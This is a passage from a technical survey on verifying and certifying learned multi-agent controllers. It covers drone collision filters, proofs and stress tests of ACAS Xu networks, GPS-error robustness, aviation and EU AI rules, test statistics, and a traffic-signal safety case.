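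GCBF+ was tested more extensively in real flights. Six Crazyflie drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, and eight did so in further flights. Six also avoided static obstacles in all eight trials, and in another test they avoided an obstacle that a person moved unpredictably. The theorem behind GCBF+ covers teams of any size, but only if the learned function meets the barrier condition everywhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that verifying this for a neural network is difficult, if not impossible.

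Drone teams can avoid a central calculation without removing the filter. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) give each drone a small filter that considers only its most urgent neighbour. They calculate the barrier from the equations of motion instead of learning it. In a simulation with eight drones, their method had no near-collisions, while DG-PPO, which uses a learned barrier, had them in 9.1% of recorded moments.

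A filter that checks drones in pairs can fail when one drone is between two others, because it may be able to dodge either one but not both. The policy therefore loses reward during training when several neighbours come close at once. With the filter on in flight, three Crazyflies trained this way finished their course in 12.95 seconds, compared with 25.29 seconds for a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint, so it had to come round again.

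*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also argues for using the same filter in training and operation, since the policy can then learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. Two other methods keep a safety calculation running on each agent. In *HMARL-CBF*, by Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), every agent solves its own small barrier problem at each step. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, replace that problem with a direct formula, and their policies trained with 3 agents kept nearly perfect safety rates with up to 21. If drones can sense their neighbours reliably, such a local filter offers protection that a distilled policy lacks, and each drone can handle the computation.

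### Disturbances missing from the tests

Gadipudi and colleagues varied the number of drones and the layout, but only with accurate sensors and working drones. The policy takes the drone's distance to each obstacle as an input. If that reading is 8 cm too long, a policy that perfectly copies the velocity-command filter can let the drone cross the entire 7.5 cm margin and hit the obstacle. The original filter would fail in the same way with the same reading. Distillation could address this if errors were added to the policy's distance readings while the filter's correction was calculated from the true positions.

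The tests also left out wind, late sensor data, moving obstacles and the downward airflow from a drone flying above another, and no drone lost a motor or ignored its commands. The guarantee for pairs requires each drone to keep to its half of the limit, which a failed drone would not do. The filter by Choi and colleagues also assumes that both drones try to avoid each other, so leaving a filter on does not by itself solve the problem of a failed drone.

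A distilled policy has no second component to catch its mistakes, as the contact between the two Crazyflies showed. But each drone can calculate its own share of $\nu$ in flight without solving an optimization problem. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to use this value to find situations that need more distillation. An operator could also use it as an alarm that makes the drone brake and hover, although the sensor errors described above would distort it too.

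## Aircraft collision avoidance: formal proofs and searches for failures

The drone tests counted collisions in whatever situations arose. Engineers can also try to prove that a controller behaves correctly in every situation of a certain kind, or search for situations in which it fails. Both approaches are best documented for ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft.

### A decision table and its compressed copy

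The designers of ACAS X modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed in advance a large table of the best advice for each situation. ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, gives vertical advice such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". ACAS Xu, for drones, advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. In 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the older system on airliners, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018).

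The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes an experimental replacement made up of 45 small neural networks, which approximate the table in about 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

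The designers computed the table instead of training several agents together, and the networks only copy it, so this is not MARL. But as with a learned team, engineers need a way to know what the networks will do when aircraft affect one another.

### What a proof about a network covers

Suppose a tiny network decides whether a drone should turn, based on the distance $x$ to another aircraft in kilometres:

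$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad y = 1.5 - h_1 + h_2.$$

The drone turns if $y$ is positive. The claim to prove is that it turns at every distance from 0 to 2 km.

The simplest method propagates the input range through the network. Over these distances, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $1.5 - 2 + 0 = -0.5$ and $1.5 - 0 + 1 = 2.5$. The lower limit is negative, so this attempt fails. But no single distance gives −0.5, because $h_1 = 2$ requires a distance of 2 km and $h_2 = 0$ requires at most 1 km.

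The proof has two cases. Up to 1 km, $h_2$ is zero and $y = 1.5 - x$, which is at least 0.5. Beyond 1 km, $y = 1.5 - x + (x - 1) = 0.5$. The drone therefore turns at every distance in the range, including the infinitely many that finite testing would leave unchecked. The proof doesn't show that turning is the right decision, or that the drone turns early enough.

A network with 300 such units could have up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Modern tools use a method called branch and bound, which calculates tighter bounds to settle most cases at once and splits into separate cases only where necessary.

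The first proofs for ACAS Xu date from 2017, when a tool called Reluplex checked ten properties of the networks. One was that a network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 186 checks based on the same properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. One current tool, PyRAT, needed about two seconds or less for each of the first 28.

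Neural network verification is a growing field. Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 rankings list 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including all 18 for an image network with 138 million parameters, but only 63% of a set chosen for difficulty. For traffic-sign networks with mostly binary weights, the tools found violations in up to 36 of 45 cases and did not prove the property in any. The type of network and the property being checked can therefore matter more than the network's size.

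The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, made no such errors and came second. On a benchmark of small image networks with attention, one tool reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. Its designers had removed most of the false properties, so the benchmark can't be used to detect a tool that reports proofs too readily. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce a proof with each positive answer so that a separate program can check it.

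### From one decision to a whole encounter

Two drones may each satisfy the property "turn if another aircraft is ahead" and still collide. If one is flying north and turns right, and the other is flying south towards it and turns left, both veer east and stay on a collision course. Ruling this out requires closed-loop verification, in which the proof covers how the aircraft move, how their decisions affect each other and how the collision avoidance advice changes from second to second.

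Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the 45 networks under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, a drone that followed the advice at once, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

One method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them, so the networks have finitely many possible inputs. It then works backwards from every near collision, one second at a time, to find the earlier situations that could have led there. If no path goes back to a safe starting distance, the rounded system is safe. If one does, the method replays it with the original networks.

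The first attempt divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and usually found a real failure within a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. A few seconds before another near collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The angle to the other aircraft had just passed from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

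Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. One proof covers drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than most drones can fly. It took 32 minutes to check 3.7 million groups. Another covers one pair of lower speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the other aircraft. Both proofs apply to the rounded system, so developers would have to keep the rounding step in the aircraft to rely on them. The failures concern an early experimental compression and don't show that ACAS X itself is unsafe.

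An earlier study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), verified closed-loop safety for two simplified open-source systems inspired by ACAS X. Bak and Tran cite an analysis of one of them, HorizontalCAS, that took 227 processor-hours at the same pair of lower speeds. Their own proof at those speeds covered the larger ACAS Xu networks and took about a minute on a 128-processor server.

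In the proofs by Bak and Tran, the other aircraft never reacts. The problem becomes harder if it can react or if there is a third aircraft. Describing two aircraft takes five quantities, which are two coordinates of relative position, the relative heading and the two speeds. A third aircraft adds four more. Dividing each quantity into ten intervals gives a grid of 100,000 cells for two aircraft and a billion for three.

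*Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to closed-loop systems with a single neural controller. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) develops a method for several neural agents that remember past observations and interact with an uncertain environment. The method can express properties such as "this agent always stays in the safe region". This is much closer to what a MARL team needs, but the method may still be too slow for a team of useful size.

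The 2026 competition also added ACAS Xu checks that relate several inputs or networks to one another, and α,β-CROWN settled all 100. Such checks could help compare the simultaneous decisions of two aircraft, but they still don't cover how an encounter develops over time.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing makes no attempt at a proof. It uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely path to a failure:

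$$\max_{x_0, x_1, \dots} \; \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{\text{end}} \in E.$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $p$ is its probability in situation $s_t$, and $E$ is the set of failures. The search program receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step, so summing the rewards corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, which guides the search towards closer encounters.

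A near collision that requires three unusual manoeuvres, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 0.001. The search ranks this near collision above one that requires a single extreme manoeuvre with a probability of 0.0001. Minimax training, by contrast, does not weight the disturbances in the uncertainty set by their probability.

Lee and colleagues had the ACAS X software only as a finished program and couldn't read its internal state, so their search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The seeds determined how the pilots flew when they had no advice to follow. By replaying the same seeds, the search could return to an earlier point in the simulation and try different seeds from there.

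Of 100 searches that started from two-aircraft encounters likely to become dangerous, 18 found a near mid-air collision. Of 100 searches with three aircraft, 25 found one. These rates measure how often the search succeeded, not how often near mid-air collisions happen in flight. In many of the failures, the pilots did something very unusual, such as initially flying against the collision avoidance system's advice.

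The most instructive failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. In rare cases, each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same vertical instruction and converged without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. The pairwise filters for drones have a similar weakness when one drone is caught between two others.

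A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for situations in which only one fails. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. A developer could use the same comparison to check whether retraining a team of agents has introduced new weaknesses.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the search for ACAS X failures in encounters with two or three aircraft. The fault-injection agent in the highway merging study searched for failures of a MARL team in a similar way, but didn't consider how likely the faults were. Including likelihood in the search would help an operator decide which failures to fix first.

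### What each method can establish

| Method | Can establish | Leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A property holds in every case the model covers | Whether the model matches reality | The rounded ACAS Xu networks are safe at high drone speeds |
| Random tests | How often failures occur in the assumed traffic, within a margin of error | Rare failures, and traffic unlike the assumed traffic | In 75 million simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17% fewer near collisions than TCAS |
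| Failure search | A failure exists, and how it comes about | How common failures are, and whether others remain | Three aircraft receive conflicting messages |

Random testing needs a very large number of simulations to find rare failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations in which the aircraft converged vertically, and found an average of 0.07 failures per batch. If failures are independent, about 93% of batches would contain no failures, even though the system is unsafe. The random tests also missed more extreme failures. In level flight, no failure in 150 million simulations had a drone speed above 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

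A failure search is faster than a formal proof, but finding no failure doesn't prove safety. Each of the 82 two-aircraft searches that found no near collision may have missed one, or there may have been none to find.

### Learned separation with false positions

MARL has a more direct role in keeping delivery drones apart. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy shared by all drones on fixed routes that cross and merge. Every second, each drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up, based on its own state and on broadcasts from up to five others within 500 m. Every drone gets its position from GPS, so interference can corrupt both its own position data and the positions it receives from others. The paper defines a near collision as two drones coming within 100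 m of each other, so its counts aren't comparable with those for ACAS X.

During training, the program replaces the true traffic picture $s$ with a false one, $\tilde s$, with probability $R$ at each step:

$$\tilde{s} = s - \kappa \odot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(s)\big).$$

The vector $\kappa$ contains the largest errors considered, such as 60 m in each position coordinate, and $V$ is a critic trained on accurate data. The formula shifts every entry by its maximum error in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas ERNIE's search takes several steps.

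Suppose two drones are 150 m apart along one axis. If the critic gives a larger gap a higher value, the formula shifts each drone's reported position 60 m towards the other, so the gap appears to be 30 m. It therefore tends to make traffic look more dangerous than it is. An attacker who wanted a collision would make the gap look larger, and training on false alarms, though useful, doesn't necessarily prepare a drone for that.

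The training loss also has two penalties. The first, much like ERNIE's, penalizes differences between the policy's actions when it is given the true picture and when it is given the false one. The second keeps the policy close to an earlier version trained on accurate data. Without it, the drones had many near collisions even when GPS worked perfectly.

In simulation, the ordinary policy had almost no near collisions up to $R \approx 0.25$, and the robust policy had almost none up to about 0.35. At $R = 0.95$, the ordinary policy had about 18 per episode and the robust one about 5. Five near collisions per episode is still far too many, so drones would need another way to keep apart when GPS fails almost completely.

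The theoretical guarantee is weak, as it was for ERNIE. If $B$ is the average difference between the policy's responses to the true and false pictures, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of an action, the expected loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\, Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 0.35$ and $B = 0.01$, the bound is $4.9\,Q_{\max}$. Two values can never differ by more than $2\,Q_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $B$ is below about 0.0017.

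The false observations are also independent from one second to the next. A real attacker may first match the true GPS signal and then slowly shift the reported position so that the motion looks plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect the policy's advantage to shrink under such persistent attacks. They also compared it only with a policy trained without false data, so training with random position errors might have worked equally well.

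### Correcting the positions or the action

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) adds a safety module to a policy trained only on accurate positions. The position errors hide danger by making drones look farther apart than they are. The parameter $R$ sets the size of these errors, up to 60 m per coordinate at $R = 1$.

The module first calculates the most dangerous traffic state consistent with the readings. If it assumes an error of up to 42 m in each drone's position, it treats a drone reported 250 m straight ahead as 166 m away. It can then use this worst-case state in an action filter, which is an ordinary safety filter with a barrier condition, or in an observation filter, which passes the state to the policy and leaves the choice of action to the policy.

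The action filter made no measurable difference. The observation filter, set to errors of 42 m, gave these near collisions per episode:

| Size of errors ($R$) | Without filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each component plans. The barrier condition covers only the next second, while the policy has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds, and the action filter interrupts them. The same could happen to any team with a filter that covers only a short time ahead. This is a reason to prefer filters that check a whole manoeuvre, like the braking filter for cars.

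With accurate GPS, the observation filter seems to do harm. The two rates correspond to two and eight near collisions in 100 episodes, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, a filter that is always on pays off only if GPS is degraded often enough. For errors at $R = 0.25$, the break-even share of episodes $p$ follows from

$$0.06\,(1-p) = 0.17\,p, \qquad p \approx 26\%.$$

For errors at $R = 1$ it is about 9%. If interference is rarer than that, it would be better to switch the filter on only when the receiver reports a poor signal, though a skilled attacker may be able to interfere without triggering such a report.

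The observation filter is only as safe as the policy that acts on its output, so only the action filter can have a formal guarantee of its own, which may matter for certification. But the action filter's prediction assumes that the other drone keeps its speed for the next second, and in this traffic every drone may change speed at once.

Neither study formally verified its policy or searched for likely failures. Both counted near collisions in simulated episodes, so their evidence belongs in the "random tests" row of the table above, although an adversary chose the position errors. The policy of Zongo and colleagues uses attention and has 36 input numbers, while an ACAS Xu network has five. Current tools might still prove a property of a single decision, for example that a drone never speeds up towards another within 150 m, even if positions are off by 60 m. They are much further from proving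 a property of several drones over a whole encounter.

A failure search would be easier to add because the simulator already exists. It could let the GPS error drift slowly, as in a real attack, and look for the most likely drift that brings two drones within 100 m of each other.

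## Rules and standards: the evidence required before use

It is hard to say what an aviation authority would accept from a drone policy, although none would accept five near collisions per episode. Several rules and standards for AI in safety-related equipment are still drafts, and the published ones contain little that is specific to reinforcement learning.

### What applies now and what is still a draft

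The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) or acts under human oversight (Level 2). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning later. The comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in September, EASA still had to respond to the comments and write a second proposal for individual areas of aviation.

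EASA's concept paper, a sketch of future guidance, goes further. The latest final issue, from March 2024, stops at Level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. A team of drones that keep apart from each other without a pilot's decisions would be at Level 3.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes the evidence it looks for. Developers should state the conditions in which the system will operate, test it in normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and link the results to the safety assessment. They should also plan how to detect declining performance in service. EASA's proposed rules do not permit learning during operation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that training happens offline and each update goes through a documented change process.

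The industry standard ARP6983 / ED-324 is meant to supply the engineering detail. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns offline from examples with known answers. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue. Developers can't use the first issue above development assurance level C, which is for failures that significantly reduce safety margins. Failures that could kill people call for level A or B, so a system whose failure could cause a mid-air collision is outside the draft's scope. The committee aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The page also gives a target of 30 June 2027 for a separate report on the gaps for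 reinforcement learning.

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is a plan and sets no technical requirements for developers. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and recommends starting with low-risk uses.

Traffic signals and power grids come more directly under the EU's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Those other systems would include a neighbouring signal with its own learned policy. The article lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. Systems may keep learning in operation if the provider limits the risk that biased outputs feed back into later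 inputs.

These obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a July 2026 amendment now in force, postponed the high-risk rules. Mondaq reports that the rules for separate systems in fields such as critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

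Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to every controller. For aircraft, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* only requires the regulator to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules, and Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* does the same for road vehicles. For infrastructure, much depends on whether the policy is a "safety component", which the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) calls crucial for classification. A policy whose failure could leave cars standing on a railway crossing would probably count, but one that only shortens traffic queues and operates behind a conflict monitor might not.

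Developers also lack a recognized way to show that they meet Article 15. A system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to conform, but European Parliament Research notes that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. According to Tjhay and colleagues, ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, mainly suits classification and regression. It defines properties such as stability (the output stays the same when the input is disturbed) but gives no performance measures for them.

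IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, predates modern learned controllers. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A system that operates continuously may fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), describes how AI could fit into this framework, including designs in which a conventional component supervises the AI. The report contains only guidance, and a follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends two older standards to AI, one on malfunctions and one on systems that work as designed but not well enough.

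| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning | Learning in operation | Several interacting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules | Draft | To follow | Not permitted | EASA's published questions treat one system at a time |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Second issue | Not permitted | Several models can form one unit, within one defined system |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | No technical requirements | Kept separate from fixed AI | No technical requirements |
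| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | General guidance, much of it on data sets | Guidance on monitoring after release | Written for systems in one vehicle |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Published | No specific method | Every change needs an impact analysis | No specific method |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Same duties as for other AI | Permitted with limits on feedback | General duty of resilience to other systems |

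The last column leaves the most work to developers. If one company trains all the traffic signals on a road, it can test them together as one system. When drones from three companies share airspace, they have no common developer to do this.

### What failure-free tests prove

The SIL targets are rates of failure per hour, so a developer needs to know what rate a test can support. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

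$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The distilled drone policies with local observation had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, which supports a collision rate of at most 3/1,800, or about 0.17% per episode. Each episode lasted at most 50 seconds, so the test covered no more than 25 hours of flight. The result is therefore consistent with one collision every 8.3 hours.

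For large airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. The target for a major failure, one in 100,000 hours, needs 300,000 hours, which is feasible for a large fleet but not for three traffic signals. A single failure in n hours of testing raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so more hours are needed. If the developers then fix the policy, the count starts again because the fixed policy is a new one.

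The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is rarely true in MARL. The 1,800 episodes came from 18 trained policies, 100 from each, and episodes flown by the same policy share its weaknesses. If the correlation within each group of 100 is only 0.05, the usual correction for grouped data divides the number of trials by $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$. That leaves about 300 effective trials and a bound of 1%. For a developer who plans to retrain, the number of policies matters more than the number of episodes. None of the 18 policies collided, but up to 15% of training runs could still produce a policy that would collide in such a test.

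Tests can also cover the wrong mix of conditions. Suppose a team of cars completes 3,000 trips without a collision, 30 of them in heavy rain. The upper bound on the collision rate is 0.1% per trip overall, but about 10% in heavy rain. If the cars then work in a city where one trip in ten is in heavy rain, the collision rate could be as high as 1%, ten times the overall bound.

Another limit of simulated trials is that they bound the failure rate only in the simulator, however many episodes developers run. If the simulated brakes are too strong, more episodes will make the estimate more precise but will not correct the error the brakes introduce. Developers therefore need some evidence that the simulator predicts the failures that matter. For example, they can check whether near misses occur in the same places in the simulator and on the street.

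### A safety case for three signals

Tests can't show that a system meets the strictest targets, so developers combine them with proofs, hardware protection and limits on use. A safety case is an argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence and states where evidence is missing. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety cases for machine learning, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a single wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding, so a multi-agent safety case needs additional arguments about how the agents affect one another.

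Suppose a city wants to use a learned policy to control traffic signals A, B and C, and a railway crosses the road between A and B, 80 m before B. The safety claim is that the signals never show conflicting greens, no queue from B reaches the crossing, and injury crashes are no more frequent than under the existing actuated control.

The claim holds only under stated operating conditions. For this road, the conditions might be that traffic is no more than 30% above normal, at most 20% of detectors are out of service, every approach has at least one working detector, and the policy's parameters stay fixed. If any condition fails, a fixed timetable takes over.

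The queue on the crossing is a hazard that arises from the agents' combined actions. A can choose a phase that is permitted and sensible for its own junction and still send cars onto the rails because B is red. The signal controllers' own rules do not prevent this, so the developers add a joint check. At 7 m per car, the stretch between the crossing and B holds 11 cars. A's green lasts at least 7 seconds and its yellow 3, and one car leaves every 2 seconds, so each green sends at least 5 cars towards B. A may therefore start a green only if no more than 6 cars are waiting at B or on their way there. The check has to happen before the green starts, because A cannot then end it until the minimum green time has passed.

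| Hazard | Protection | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | Controller rules and conflict monitor | Tests of the real equipment | Usual hardware faults |
| Queue on the railway crossing | Joint check before A's green | Proof of the counting rule, tests with real detectors | A detector at B that reads too low |
| Pedestrians who cross on red after a long wait | Maximum waiting time | Controller log | How long people on this road will wait |
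| Rear-end crashes after sudden changes | None beyond yellow and clearance times | Hard braking in simulation and on the street | Link between hard braking and injuries |
| Mismatched timing when one signal leaves the team | Whole team switches to the timetable | Hardware-in-the-loop test | Loss of the link that carries the switch command |

The gap in the second row is serious. If twelve cars are waiting at B and the detector reports three, the check lets A start a green phase, even though the proof of the counting rule is correct. A second detector just beyond the crossing would close most of this gap.

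The injury part of the claim is the hardest to support. If these junctions normally have two injury crashes a year, a one-year trial would need at least six to signal an increase with a false-alarm rate below 5%. If the policy doubled the true rate to four a year, there would be six or more crashes only about 21% of the time, so the trial would usually miss the change. The city therefore has to rely on hard braking and near misses, which are common enough to measure, and accept some uncertainty about how well they predict injuries.

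### From replayed data to limited authority

The developers can collect this evidence in stages, each exposing the public to slightly more risk than the last. They should set the conditions for stopping in advance, since they may be tempted to excuse a bad result afterwards. The thresholds below are examples.

| Stage | What the policy does | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed data | Receives recorded counts and returns phases that nobody carries out | More than 1% of the records lie outside the range of the training data |
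| Simulation | Controls all three simulated signals under every planned disturbance | Any condition exceeds its limit on safety cost |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Sends commands to real signal controllers connected to simulated traffic | A forbidden command passes a check, or the switch to the timetable takes more than a second |
| Running without authority | Receives live counts while the existing plan controls the lights | Any recommendation would have put cars on the crossing |
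| Limited authority | Controls the lights at certain hours and may shift each green by up to 5 seconds | A queue reaches the crossing, or hard braking rises by 30% |

In both replay and running without authority, the traffic results from the existing plan. If the policy had kept A green for ten seconds longer, the queue at B would have been different, and so would every later decision. These stages can show that the inputs look like the training data and that no single recommendation is dangerous, but not what happens when three policies respond to queues they have created themselves. The developers depend on simulation for that until the policy gets some authority.

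Running the policy without authority is still useful for finding faults in the data. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper would let developers gather real-world data this way, in "shadow operations". If the policy makes no dangerous recommendation in four weeks (672 hours), the true rate could still be one every nine days, so this stage can't replace the joint check.

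The city should expand the policy's authority in two ways, by permitting larger changes and by adding signals. If it starts with B alone, the policy works beside two signals that follow the old plan. That combination may never have occurred in training, so the developers need to simulate it first. A successful trial at B also provides no evidence about coordination, so adding a second learned signal calls for the same caution as the first day of the trial.

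The trial must also last long enough for its stopping condition to work. If cars brake hard twice an hour under the existing plan, about 100 events should occur in 50 hours, with a standard deviation of about 10, so an increase to 130 would be clear. In five hours, with 10 events expected and a standard deviation of about 3, the same 30% increase would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

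### The backup controller and runtime assurance

In the trial, the fixed timetable is the backup controller. A backup must keep the process safe starting from any state in which it might take over, so the developers should test the timetable with full queues as well as empty roads.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 for drones and extended to other aircraft systems in 2021, describes this kind of design. It is called runtime assurance because the protection works during operation. The complex function is the part that is too complex for ordinary certification. A safety monitor watches the aircraft's state, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when the monitor detects that a limit is near. Developers apply the strict process to the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and their inputs. The practice does not grant approval, so an authority still has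 to accept it for a given aircraft.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft contains a related idea for Level 3, in which an independent oversight system monitors in place of a human.

With several agents, someone has to decide which ones switch together. If each signal can return to its timetable separately, three signals have eight combinations of learned and fixed control, and twenty signals have more than a million. Few developers could test them all. If the whole team switches together, developers only have to test two modes and the transition between them, but one faulty detector at C can end the benefits of the policy at A and B. For three signals, joint switching is the better choice. In a large city, switching signals in small groups would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the developers also test the borders between groups.

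Drones are harder to protect in this way. Signals can follow a timetable indefinitely, but a hovering drone drains its battery and blocks the route for others. If several drones switch to hovering at once, they may be too close together. The recovery function therefore has to cover the whole team, but F3269 is written for one aircraft at a time, so developers have to work out the team-level design themselves.

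The time from fault to recovery also needs a limit. Suppose a monitor checks once a second and requires three bad readings in a row to avoid false alarms, and the backup needs another five seconds to take effect. The team is unprotected for up to about eight seconds after the fault. This monitor would suit a road, but it would be too slow for a microgrid, where a voltage fault can trip an inverter in less than a second.

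### Retraining an approved system

New traffic patterns will eventually make the policy perform worse, and the city will want to retrain it. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start do not count as substantial, so describing future retraining in the first application can avoid a new assessment. A planned change still needs evidence that the new policy is safe.

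| Change | Evidence that can stay | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Another robustness method, such as ERNIE | List of hazards, proof of the joint check, tests of controllers and backup | All tests of the policy, running without authority, limited authority |
| A fourth signal | Tests of the existing hardware | List of hazards, joint checks, message timing, all tests of the team |
| A new simulator, same policy | Hardware tests and street measurements | All simulated tests |

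A new robustness method leaves the equipment unchanged, but it can change every decision the policy makes, so results for the old policy become a baseline. The check may also have to reject the new policy's actions more often. Developers should measure this, because the backup has to handle the additional interventions.

Adding agents to a team changes the hazards. For example, a fourth signal between B and C could create a second stretch where queues block a side road. In the drone tests, policies trained with three drones did well in teams of eight but collided in teams of twenty, so success at one team size is weak evidence of success at a larger one. A proof still holds only if it covers teams of any size and the new agent meets its assumptions.

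If only the simulator changes, the policy on the street is as safe or unsafe as before, but the change affects how far the old simulated results can be trusted. The developers can rerun the approved policy in the new simulator and compare the results with street data. If failures appear in the new simulator that did not appear in the old one, the city may have to restrict the policy even though it hasn't changed.

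The final tests should stay hidden from the training team through every update. Otherwise each round of retraining adapts the policy a little more to those tests, and passing them becomes weaker evidence each time.

### Can the filter carry the safety claim?

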